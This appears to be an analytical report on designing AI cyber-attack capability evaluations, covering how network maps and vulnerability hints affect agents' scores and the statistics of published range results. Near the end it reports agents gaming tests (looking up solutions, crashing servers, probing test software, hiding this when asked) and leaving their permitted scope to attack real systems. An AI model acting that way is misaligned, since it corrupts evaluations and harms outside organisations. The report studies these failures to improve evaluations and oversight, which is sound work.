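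The scores also do not show whether a map made the attacks less noticeable by reducing the need to scan. The agents repeatedly set off honeypots (decoys that record anyone who touches them) and left other warnings in the logs, but attacks that take the same hosts get the same score however noticeable they are. On the networks with a simulated defender, setting off warnings could still lower the score indirectly.

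### Finding the right page on a website

Liu and colleagues' website tests covered 110 vulnerabilities in 15 applications. Here the middle level gave the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the highest level added the type of each vulnerability. The table again shows averages over three attempts.

| Model | Website address only | With the vulnerable pages | With the vulnerability types too |
|---|---|---|---|
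| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

Giving the agents page addresses helped every one of them, adding 8.9 points on average, while giving them the types of vulnerability added only 1.1 points. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. The agents often stayed close to the starting page and never reached the page they needed to attack.

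The two middle levels provide different kinds of information, so comparing them does not show that knowing where things are is valuable on a website but not on a network. The web agents received only the addresses of vulnerable pages. The equivalent for a network would be a list of vulnerable hosts without their weaknesses. Liu and colleagues did not test such a list, which could have helped much more than the map because it would have allowed the agents to ignore the decoys.

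### How reliable is the 14.6-point increase?

GPT-5.5's score on the networks rose by 14.6 percentage points when it was given both the map and the list. Liu and colleagues do not state the number of targets, which is needed to judge how much of this rise could be chance. Every single-attempt score in their network results is a multiple of 1/41, so there were almost certainly 41 targets, although their description of the networks lists 43 hosts on the attack paths. If so, GPT-5.5 took 13 targets in its first attempts with the entry address and 19 with all the information.

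If the agent attacks each of n targets once, and success on one target says nothing about success on another, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two success rates p₀ and p₂ is

1.96 × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

With rates of 0.317 and 0.463 and n = 41, the margin of error on the difference is about 21 percentage points. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 36 points, so one attempt per target would not show that the information helped.

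Three attempts per target give 123 results at each level, but these results are not independent. The agent attacks a whole network in one attempt, so if it fails at the entrance, it fails on every target behind it. If all the results were independent, the margin would fall to 12 points, and the increase would be just large enough to rule out a zero effect. In the extreme case where each attempt captured either all of a network's targets or none, there would be only 8 × 3 = 24 independent results at each level, and the margin would be 27 points. The correct margin is probably between 12 and 27 points if we compare only the overall scores.

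Grouped results are a common problem in tests of language models, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that account for them. The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation methods produce standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

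The comparison becomes more precise if it uses the fact that the agent faced the same targets at both levels. For each target i, let dᵢ be the result with the information minus the result without it, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. The standard error, as given in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), is then

√[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))].

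Suppose GPT-5.5's 19 successes in its first attempts with full information included all 13 of its earlier ones. Six targets would have changed from failure to success, and the margin of error would be about 11 points instead of 21. If it had lost five of the earlier targets and gained 11 new ones, the increase would still be 14.6 points, but the margin of error would be about 19. Comparing results target by target therefore narrows the margin of error most when the agent tends to succeed on the same targets each time.

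GPT-5.5's successes appear to have been concentrated on the easier targets. It took 31.7% of targets per attempt, so if every target had been equally difficult, it would have taken about 68% (1 − 0.683³) at least once in three attempts, but it took only 44%. A target-by-target comparison would probably give a noticeably smaller margin, but it requires individual results, and the published tables contain only totals.

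More attempts on these eight networks would reduce the effect of luck, but would not show whether the list is equally useful on other networks. The researchers may have happened to choose networks where it helps unusually much or unusually little, and only testing more networks can reduce that uncertainty.

Averaging across all six agents gives stronger evidence. If their results count as separate experiments, the list's average effect is 9.1 points, with a margin of error between 4 points, if targets are fully independent, and 9 points, if attempts are all-or-nothing. The list therefore almost certainly helped on these networks. The map's average effect is −0.9 points, with a margin of error between 4 and 8 points, so the map could have helped by a few points without the test detecting it.

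The levels are also cumulative, so no agent received the list without the map. The list may have worked just as well alone, or the map may have become useful once the agent knew which hosts were vulnerable and needed to reach them. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a test with the list alone.

### A larger test of the map

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,148 generated networks. Each contained three vulnerable hosts that the agent had to compromise in order, and the table shows how often it compromised all three.

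| Model | Entry address and objective | With the map | With the map, services, vulnerabilities and passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map added 2.1 to 4.7 points, and the remaining information added 16.9 to 35.6 points. The map's effect is small, but the agents started from such low scores that it increased their successes by about a third to a half. This effect is also compatible with the AgentCyberRange results, whose margin is wide enough to include it.

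Kimi-K3 scored 4.7 points higher with the map. If all 1,148 results were independent, the margin of error on that gain would be about 3 points. But the 1,148 networks contain only 287 different attack paths, each in four versions with different numbers of extra hosts, and if the four versions always produced the same result, the margin would be about 6 points. Jiang and colleagues calculated a margin of 16 points for differences between matched results by assuming the worst possible variation, which makes it too wide to reveal much about small effects. All four models improved with the map, so a real but modest benefit is more likely than not.

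With only the entry address, Kimi-K3 compromised at least the first host in 46% of the attempts that Jiang and colleagues kept, compared with 53% with the map and 74% with all the information. In 33%, 38% and 76% of those successful attempts, respectively, it went on to compromise all three hosts. The map therefore helped a little at both stages. It is not obvious why the map should help with the first host, whose address the agent already had, so chance may account for part of the gain.

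In both studies, the strongest agents gained the most from the list. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gained at least twice as much as the other four agents on AgentCyberRange, and Kimi-K3 gained twice as much as GPT-5.6-Luna on the generated networks. A weaker agent may fail to carry out an attack even when it knows which vulnerability to use.

Jiang and colleagues also measured the effect of extra hosts. When the number of visible hosts rose from about 7 to about 50, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2% and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177, even though the agent knew which hosts to attack. The median attempt on the largest networks lasted 57 minutes, close to the one-hour limit, so some attempts may have failed only because time ran out. The researchers reported this comparison only for agents with full information. Extra hosts would probably hinder an agent more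 if it had to work out which ones mattered.

Few other experiments directly address how much a map helps. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) tested several kinds of agent on an unfamiliar simulated network. An agent based on a language model, with no prior knowledge of the topology, succeeded in 95% of its attempts, taking about 31 steps on average. No agent received a map for comparison, but a map could have raised this success rate by at most five percentage points.

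### People and agents on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on the live network of a large university's computer science department. The network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnetworks. Both groups received the address ranges they were allowed to test and an account with a student's access rights, but no network map or list of vulnerabilities.

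The researchers scored each valid finding for its technical difficulty and severity. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one language model to supervise others, gives each of them separate tasks, and checks their findings before submitting them. A version using a mixture of models made nine valid findings and came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A version using only GPT-5 came seventh. The best of the existing agents, OpenAI's Codex, did better than only two of the professionals. Three other existing agents found nothing because they refused the task or got stuck.

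The winning professional did significant research on the university's public systems before receiving the computer for the test, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity sped up the work. The professional scored 111.4 and ARTEMIS scored 95.2. Without the head start, the professional might have finished behind ARTEMIS.

Everyone could discover hosts by scanning, and the professionals all began that way. They found it much harder to examine all the hosts they discovered. Two vulnerabilities turned up in most of their reports, but only one or two people found most of the others. With 8,000 hosts and about ten hours of work, each person could examine only a small part of the network closely. A map would have saved some scanning but would not have shown which hosts were worth examining.

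Scanning without a map was also safer than it would be for a real intruder, because the university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

### Hints about four missed vulnerabilities

Lin and colleagues then chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They asked the GPT-5 version to look for each one with five levels of hint, from detailed help to only the host's name. It had one attempt of up to two hours at each level.

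| Vulnerability | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Host only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server that sends messages without a login | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Database flaw in a web application | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Web form that stores harmful scripts | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Remote console that needs no login | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

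ARTEMIS found each of the four vulnerabilities at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it was technically able to exploit them and that its main weakness was recognising them. The results for three of the four fit this conclusion, because ARTEMIS found them when given the most detailed hints but not when given only the host name.

The remote console is the exception, but the study's text and table give conflicting results for it. According to the text, ARTEMIS found the console only with the medium and high hints. According to the table, it succeeded with the medium hint and with the host name alone, but failed with the high hint. The table is probably right, because the text also mentions four attempts in which ARTEMIS submitted nothing, and there are four only if the attempt with the high hint is included.

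ARTEMIS made only one attempt at each hint level, so it is impossible to tell whether a detailed hint made the console harder to find or ARTEMIS was unlucky. It also found the script flaw with a low-detail hint but not with a medium-detail one. In both cases, chance is the more likely reason that ARTEMIS did worse with a more detailed hint.

Naming the vulnerable host helps an agent more than a map of the whole network would, because it narrows the search from 8,000 hosts to one. Even with this hint, ARTEMIS found only one of the four vulnerabilities. It often reported minor flaws on the host and moved on before it reached the important one. But ARTEMIS had already missed all four, so the result probably understates how much a host name would help with an average vulnerability.

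The GPT-5 version had already found the console's web interface during the main test and reported two minor configuration errors in it, so finding the host was not the obstacle. Eight of the ten professionals used the same interface to take control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS could not operate graphical interfaces and instead searched online for known flaws in the console's software. On an older server, its reliance on text commands helped. The professionals' browsers would not load the server's outdated web page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

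## What should a capability test tell the agent, and what should it hide?

Lin and colleagues learned why ARTEMIS had missed four vulnerabilities only by rerunning it with hints. Many testers give the agent only one level of information, so they have to decide in advance whether the score should reflect its skill at searching as well as attacking. That choice depends mainly on which real attacker the test should represent. Testers who can do more runs can avoid the choice by testing the same agent with and without the network map.

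### Reasons to give the agent the map

Developers and governments use capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they want to know what an attacker could do with it under favorable conditions. An ideal attacker would score at least as well with a map of the network as without one. But real agents can do worse with more information, so a cautious tester should run the test at several levels of information and use the highest score.

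The highest of several scores tends to be slightly too high, because luck affects which score is highest. If an agent's true success rate were 50% at each of four levels, and the tester made 100 independent runs at each, the highest score would average about 55%. This error does little harm when the tester wants an upper estimate.

Some attackers already know at least part of the network. An employee can look up parts of it, and an intruder may have spent weeks exploring it before turning to an AI agent. In one scenario in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model played an employee of a made-up company who attacks the company's internal systems.

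Extra information can also get an agent past obstacles that the test is not about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a range called Cooling Tower that focuses on the technology used to run industrial equipment. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model did not complete this range because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Hints about the IT sections would have let AISI test the industrial part.

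Saving time and effort is a weaker argument for giving the agent a map. A map can save an agent some search time, but the saving on AgentCyberRange was small. The builders of a range already have its map, but the owner of a real network may have to compile and check one. More information can also create more work afterwards. When AISI tested its own cloud systems, analysing the source code was easy to set up but took more staff time than any other method, because experienced engineers had to pick out the important reports.

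### Reasons to hide the map

An outside attacker has to search the network, using scans that might set off an alarm. A test that provides the map leaves out much of this searching and scanning. Suppose two agents both take D in the four-host network in 60% of their attempts when they have the map. Without it, one succeeds in 55% of attempts and the other in 10%. A tester who always gave them the map would rate them equally dangerous, but keeping network documents secret would help a defender a lot against the second agent and very little against the first.

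A low score without a network map does not prove that an outsider using the agent would fail, because the outsider could scan the network with ordinary tools and give the agent the results. The score measures how well the agent works alone, which matters most for attackers who lack the skill to help it.

### Matching the information to the attacker

The table suggests what to give an agent that represents each kind of attacker.

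| Attacker | Where the attack starts | Information to give |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no preparation | The internet | The organisation's name or public addresses |
| Outsider who has scouted | The internet | Also public records and the results of scans from outside |
| Intruder on an infected workstation | One host inside | Whatever that host and its user's account reveal |
| Ordinary employee | One host inside, with a valid account | Also the names and purposes of the systems used at work |
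| Former administrator | The internet, perhaps with an old account | An old map and old configurations, partly out of date |
| Current administrator | Inside, with extensive access | The current map, configurations and latest vulnerability scan |

A complete map is realistic for an attacker who has already been inside the network or obtained internal documents. Scouting from outside does not justify giving the agent one, because an outsider to the four-host network could study W for months without learning that D exists.

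If the agent is given a former administrator's map, the map needs deliberate errors. The tester could draw the map, then move a few hosts and change some links before the attack begins. This would measure whether the agent notices when its information is wrong, which matters because the Canadian Traveller results showed that relying on a forecast can lead to a worse result than having none.

### What did the published range results measure?

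AISI's best-known results come from The Last Ones (TLO), a simulated corporate network with about 20 hosts in four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps and ends with stealing data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

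Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete TLO. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 completed TLO in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps across all ten, so its nine unsuccessful attempts averaged about 15. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

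These averages do not measure how much of the work an agent completed. According to TechInformed, the steps are checkpoints of unequal size, and the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An agent that reaches step 16 has probably done much less than half the work.

Both tests began after the attacker had gained access to the network. The testers told the agents to attack and let them use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the original set-up for TLO, agents also had some other software and Kali Linux, a standard collection of security tools. The range had no defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Its builders had included a route to the goal.

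In the post on Mythos Preview, AISI does not state whether the agent had a map or a list of vulnerabilities, but refers readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the range. AISI and CAISI do not mention a map in the assessment of Kimi K3 either. From these two accounts alone, a reader cannot tell how much of the searching the agents had to do themselves. The starting point most resembles that of an intruder on an infected workstation, who would have no map.

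If the agents had no map, giving them one might have made little difference. They could scan about 20 hosts without penalty, and a map had almost no effect on average scores in AgentCyberRange's similarly sized networks. The same map might be much more valuable on a network with defenders.

Ten attempts also leave a lot of room for chance. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and from 2% to 40% for one. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported two completions in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported three. The same post reported six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The interval for that result, 31% to 83%, overlaps with the earlier version's. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which is better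 evidence of a real improvement.

The number of steps an agent completes does not show why it got stuck. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this record whether GLM-5.2 lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long attack going. Repeating the test while giving the agent different information would help narrow down the cause. If a list of vulnerabilities got the agent moving again, it had probably struggled to find the weakness, and if the list made no difference, it had more likely struggled to carry out the attack.

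### Building the networks

A sound test needs many networks. An agent can memorise a fixed network, as Schwartz's programs did, and a language model may have read a published solution. The tester should generate new links, addresses, host names and passwords for each network and keep the scoring networks private.

A network generator can produce predictable patterns, such as the predictable seventh host in Simon and colleagues' networks. A useful check is to run a simple program that always attacks the position where the target usually appears. If it succeeds more often than random guessing would, the networks are too similar.

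Most hosts should be decoys that look as promising as the useful hosts. If every useful host runs a database and every decoy runs no services, the agent can ignore the decoys after a single scan. Better decoys run patched versions of the same services, or have a real weakness that gives access to nothing of value.

Some networks should have no way in. The tester can pair each one with a vulnerable version, for example by copying the four-host network and fixing the weakness in W. A classical planner with full knowledge can confirm that the vulnerable version has a route and the fixed one does not. This check covers only the weaknesses in the planner's model, so someone should also examine any successful attack on a supposedly secure network, in case the agent has found a new flaw.

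On secure networks, the correct answer is to stop and report that no route exists. The planner of Shmaryahu and colleagues could prove this, but an agent on an unknown network can only judge that it has tried enough. The tester should record how often the agent gives up on secure networks and on vulnerable ones. Both rates are needed because an agent that always gave up would be right every time on the secure networks.

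Each scan should use up some of the agent's time budget or risk detection, or the test will understate the value of a map. Suppose each scan has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. An agent that needs ten scans has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of detection. If a map reduces the number to three, the chance falls to 14%. Without the defender, agents with and without the map might take the target every time and get the same score. The right time or risk per scan depends on the network, so the tester should state the value used and try at least one other.

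### Giving the map and the list separately

The cumulative levels in AgentCyberRange could not separate the effect of the list from that of the map. A crossed design separates the two effects by testing all four combinations: neither, the map only, the list only, and both. The agent, networks, tools and budget stay the same, and the agent starts every run with no memory of earlier ones.

The network map should show every host and link, including decoys, without indicating which hosts matter or what they run. The vulnerability list should give each vulnerable host's address and weakness without describing the links. The list still reveals part of the map, because an address shows that a host exists and may suggest its subnetwork. To separate the two more cleanly, a tester can describe the vulnerable software and leave the agent to find where it runs.

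If the network is secure, an empty list would reveal that. The list should contain real weaknesses that do not form a route. For example, if W is secure but F and D are vulnerable, an outsider cannot use either weakness.

Here are invented scores for one agent, showing the share of vulnerable networks on which it reached the target:

| | List hidden | List given | Gain from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
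| Map hidden | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Map given | 24% | 60% | 36 points |
| Gain from the map | 4 points | 20 points | |

The main effect of a piece of information is its average gain across the two rows or columns, which is (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 points for the map and (20 + 36) / 2 = 28 points for the list. The interaction is the difference between the two gains from either piece, which is 20 − 4 = 16 points for the map and 36 − 20 = 16 points for the list. Some textbooks divide this difference by two.

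A positive interaction means that the two pieces of information together help more than the sum of their separate gains. The map hardly helps this agent until the agent knows which hosts are vulnerable and can use the map to reach them. The map's main effect of 12 points doesn't show this difference because it is an average across the two columns, and the map doesn't add 12 points in either one.

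If the tester had added the map first and then the list, the scores would have been 20%, 24% and 60%. The map would have seemed to add 4 points and the list 36. If the tester had added the list first, the scores would have been 20%, 40% and 60%, and each would have seemed to add 20 points.

The interaction can also be negative. Suppose another agent scores 20% with neither the map nor the list, 45% with either one alone, and 50% with both. The map adds 25 points on its own but only 5 when the agent already has the list, so the interaction is −20. Each piece of information partly replaces the other, perhaps because both help the agent avoid decoys.

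Scores near 0% or 100% can create a misleading interaction. If the list alone brings an agent to 95%, the map cannot add more than 5 points, however useful it is. The tester should choose networks and a budget that leave room for improvement under all four conditions.

### How many runs are enough?

An agent may behave quite differently when it attacks the same target again. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four older models 100 times each against one machine with three vulnerable services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. When the success rate is near 50%, the margin of error is still about 10 percentage points with 100 runs, and about 26 with ten.

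Newer models' results also vary between attempts. In three attempts at the websites in Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 found 31 vulnerabilities, but only 17 of them more than once. On one of the networks, it failed to exploit a service with a standard attack tool in one attempt, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took control of the host.

For the crossed design, let p₁ to p₄ be the four success rates and n the number of independent runs under each condition. The margin of error for the interaction is

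1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) / n].

The margin for each main effect is half as large as the margin for the interaction. With the scores in the table and 100 runs per condition, the main effects would be 12 ± 9 points for the map and 28 ± 9 for the list. The interaction would be 16 ± 18 points, so the test could not rule out an interaction of zero. Reducing the interaction's margin to 10 points would take about 316 runs per condition, or 1,264 in total.

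At the prices in AISI's comparison of open and closed models, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The full set of runs would therefore cost about $107,000 with Opus and $1,500 with DeepSeek. Comparing the four results network by network can reduce the number of runs needed, as it did for the two-level comparison.

Adding networks is usually better than repeating runs on a few of them. Suppose the true gain from a map varies between networks with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten networks, this variation alone gives the average gain a standard error of 20/√10 ≈ 6.3 points, no matter how often the agent attacks each one. With 100 networks, the standard error is 2 points. All the published attempts on TLO use the same network, so more attempts would show how consistent a model is on TLO but not how well it would do elsewhere.

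Some repeated attempts on the same network are still useful, because a real attacker can often try again and an average score doesn't show how much that would help. An agent with an average score of 50% might always succeed on half the networks, or it might succeed half the time on every network. Given three attempts at each network, it would succeed at least once on 50% of them in the first case and 87.5% in the second.

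The tester should also run the four conditions in random order. In Erdem's study, overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of the 100 Claude runs, and the other 61 all succeeded. If all the runs without the map took place during such an overload, the failures would look like an effect of the missing map. The tester should label technical failures separately and repeat those runs.

### Looking for leaked hints

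Hiding the map and the list does not help if the agent can get the same information from the test materials. Erdem's prompt, for example, specified which tools to use and listed the stages of the attack, including one for each of the three vulnerable services. His control program also prompted a model to move on if it stayed in one exploitation stage for too long. This was reasonable for a study of consistency, but we cannot tell from the runs whether the models would have found the services or divided their time sensibly without help.

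Host names such as "decoy-3" or "old-server" can reveal as much to the agent as a prompt. Addresses also give hints if the useful hosts always have the lowest ones. If the agent receives exactly five exploits and all five work somewhere on the network, it can infer from its tools which vulnerabilities to look for. Using the same large, standard set of tools for every network avoids this.

To check for hints, a tester can give a model the prompt, the host names and the list of tools, and ask it to guess which hosts are vulnerable without running anything. If five of 20 hosts are vulnerable, random guesses should be right about 25% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time over many networks, the information it was given contains a hint. The tester can then remove names or tools one group at a time until the guesses are no better than chance.

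Agents with internet access may look up the answer. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, which is part of NIST, searched records of past tests for "solution contamination", in which a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of the runs succeeded this way. According to NIST, only the more recent and capable models, o3 and GPT-5, had done so. The rate could be much higher on a test whose answers are easy to find. NIST also reports that in a test by Scale AI, blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

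Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined had tried prohibited shortcuts, including searching online for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the test software for answers. The models did not consistently admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the test records behind its published results, with help from an automated monitor.

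Scoring needs the same attention. On an internal CAISI benchmark of known vulnerabilities, 4.8% of runs succeeded because the agent crashed the server with a flood of requests or a similar attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. AgentCyberRange uses a marker file that the agent can create only after taking control of a host, which is harder to fake.

### Asking for the agent's own map

An agent may fail because it never found the right host, or because it found the host but could not exploit it. The tester can tell these cases apart by asking the agent for a map of what it has discovered and scoring the map separately from the attack.

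The four-host network has five links. Suppose the agent reports four links and three of them are real. Its precision, the share of reported links that exist, is 75%. Its recall, the share of real links that it reported, is 60%. An agent that guesses many links can have high recall but low precision, so the tester needs both measures. The tester can score hosts and configurations separately in the same way.

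Recall should cover only what the agent could have discovered from the hosts it controlled. If the agent never got beyond W, it could have found the link from the internet to W and the links from W to F and P, but not the two links to D. An agent that reported those three links should score 100% recall, even though it found only 60% of the network's links.

Asking an agent for a map can change the attack, because taking notes helps the agent remember what it has found. The simplest solution is to ask after the attack ends. But the agent may have forgotten some of its discoveries by then, so a low score could reflect poor memory as well as poor searching. The tester can check by looking in the agent's scan log for hosts missing from the map. If the agent has to keep a map during the attack, the instruction should be the same under all four conditions.

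In the conditions that provide the map at the start, an agent that cannot reproduce it has failed to read or remember it. Any small gain from the map would then be weak evidence of how useful the information was.

### The boundary of the test

A tester may hide the network map, the vulnerabilities and the configurations, but must tell the agent which systems it is allowed to attack. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found that the test prompts had not stated which systems were in scope. In another test, run at AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

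Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. But naming the targets is not always enough. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope in its prompt, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet, which it had left open so that they could download tools. The instructions therefore need to cover every connection the agent has, including those it legitimately needs. A local copy of the usual tools would remove much of the need for internet access.

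The tester can tell the agent which addresses it may attack without revealing the network's layout by giving it a single address block that covers the whole network, as long as everything in the block may be attacked. Listing each subnetwork separately would reveal part of the layout. The block should also be a realistic size, because a huge, mostly empty one would make searching artificially slow and exaggerate the value of knowing the layout in advance.

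If a test includes networks with no way in, the instructions should state under every condition that some networks are secure and that reporting this is a correct answer. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its scope, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage models to break rules. Anthropic has since added a test with no solution inside the permitted scope, to see whether a model will stay within it.

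Instructions alone cannot enforce the boundary. In the Anthropic incidents, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In one test, the invented target company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. Before the first run, the tester should try to reach the internet from every machine in the range and check that no invented name belongs to a real organisation. During the runs, a monitor outside the agent's control should stop any attempt to cross the boundary.
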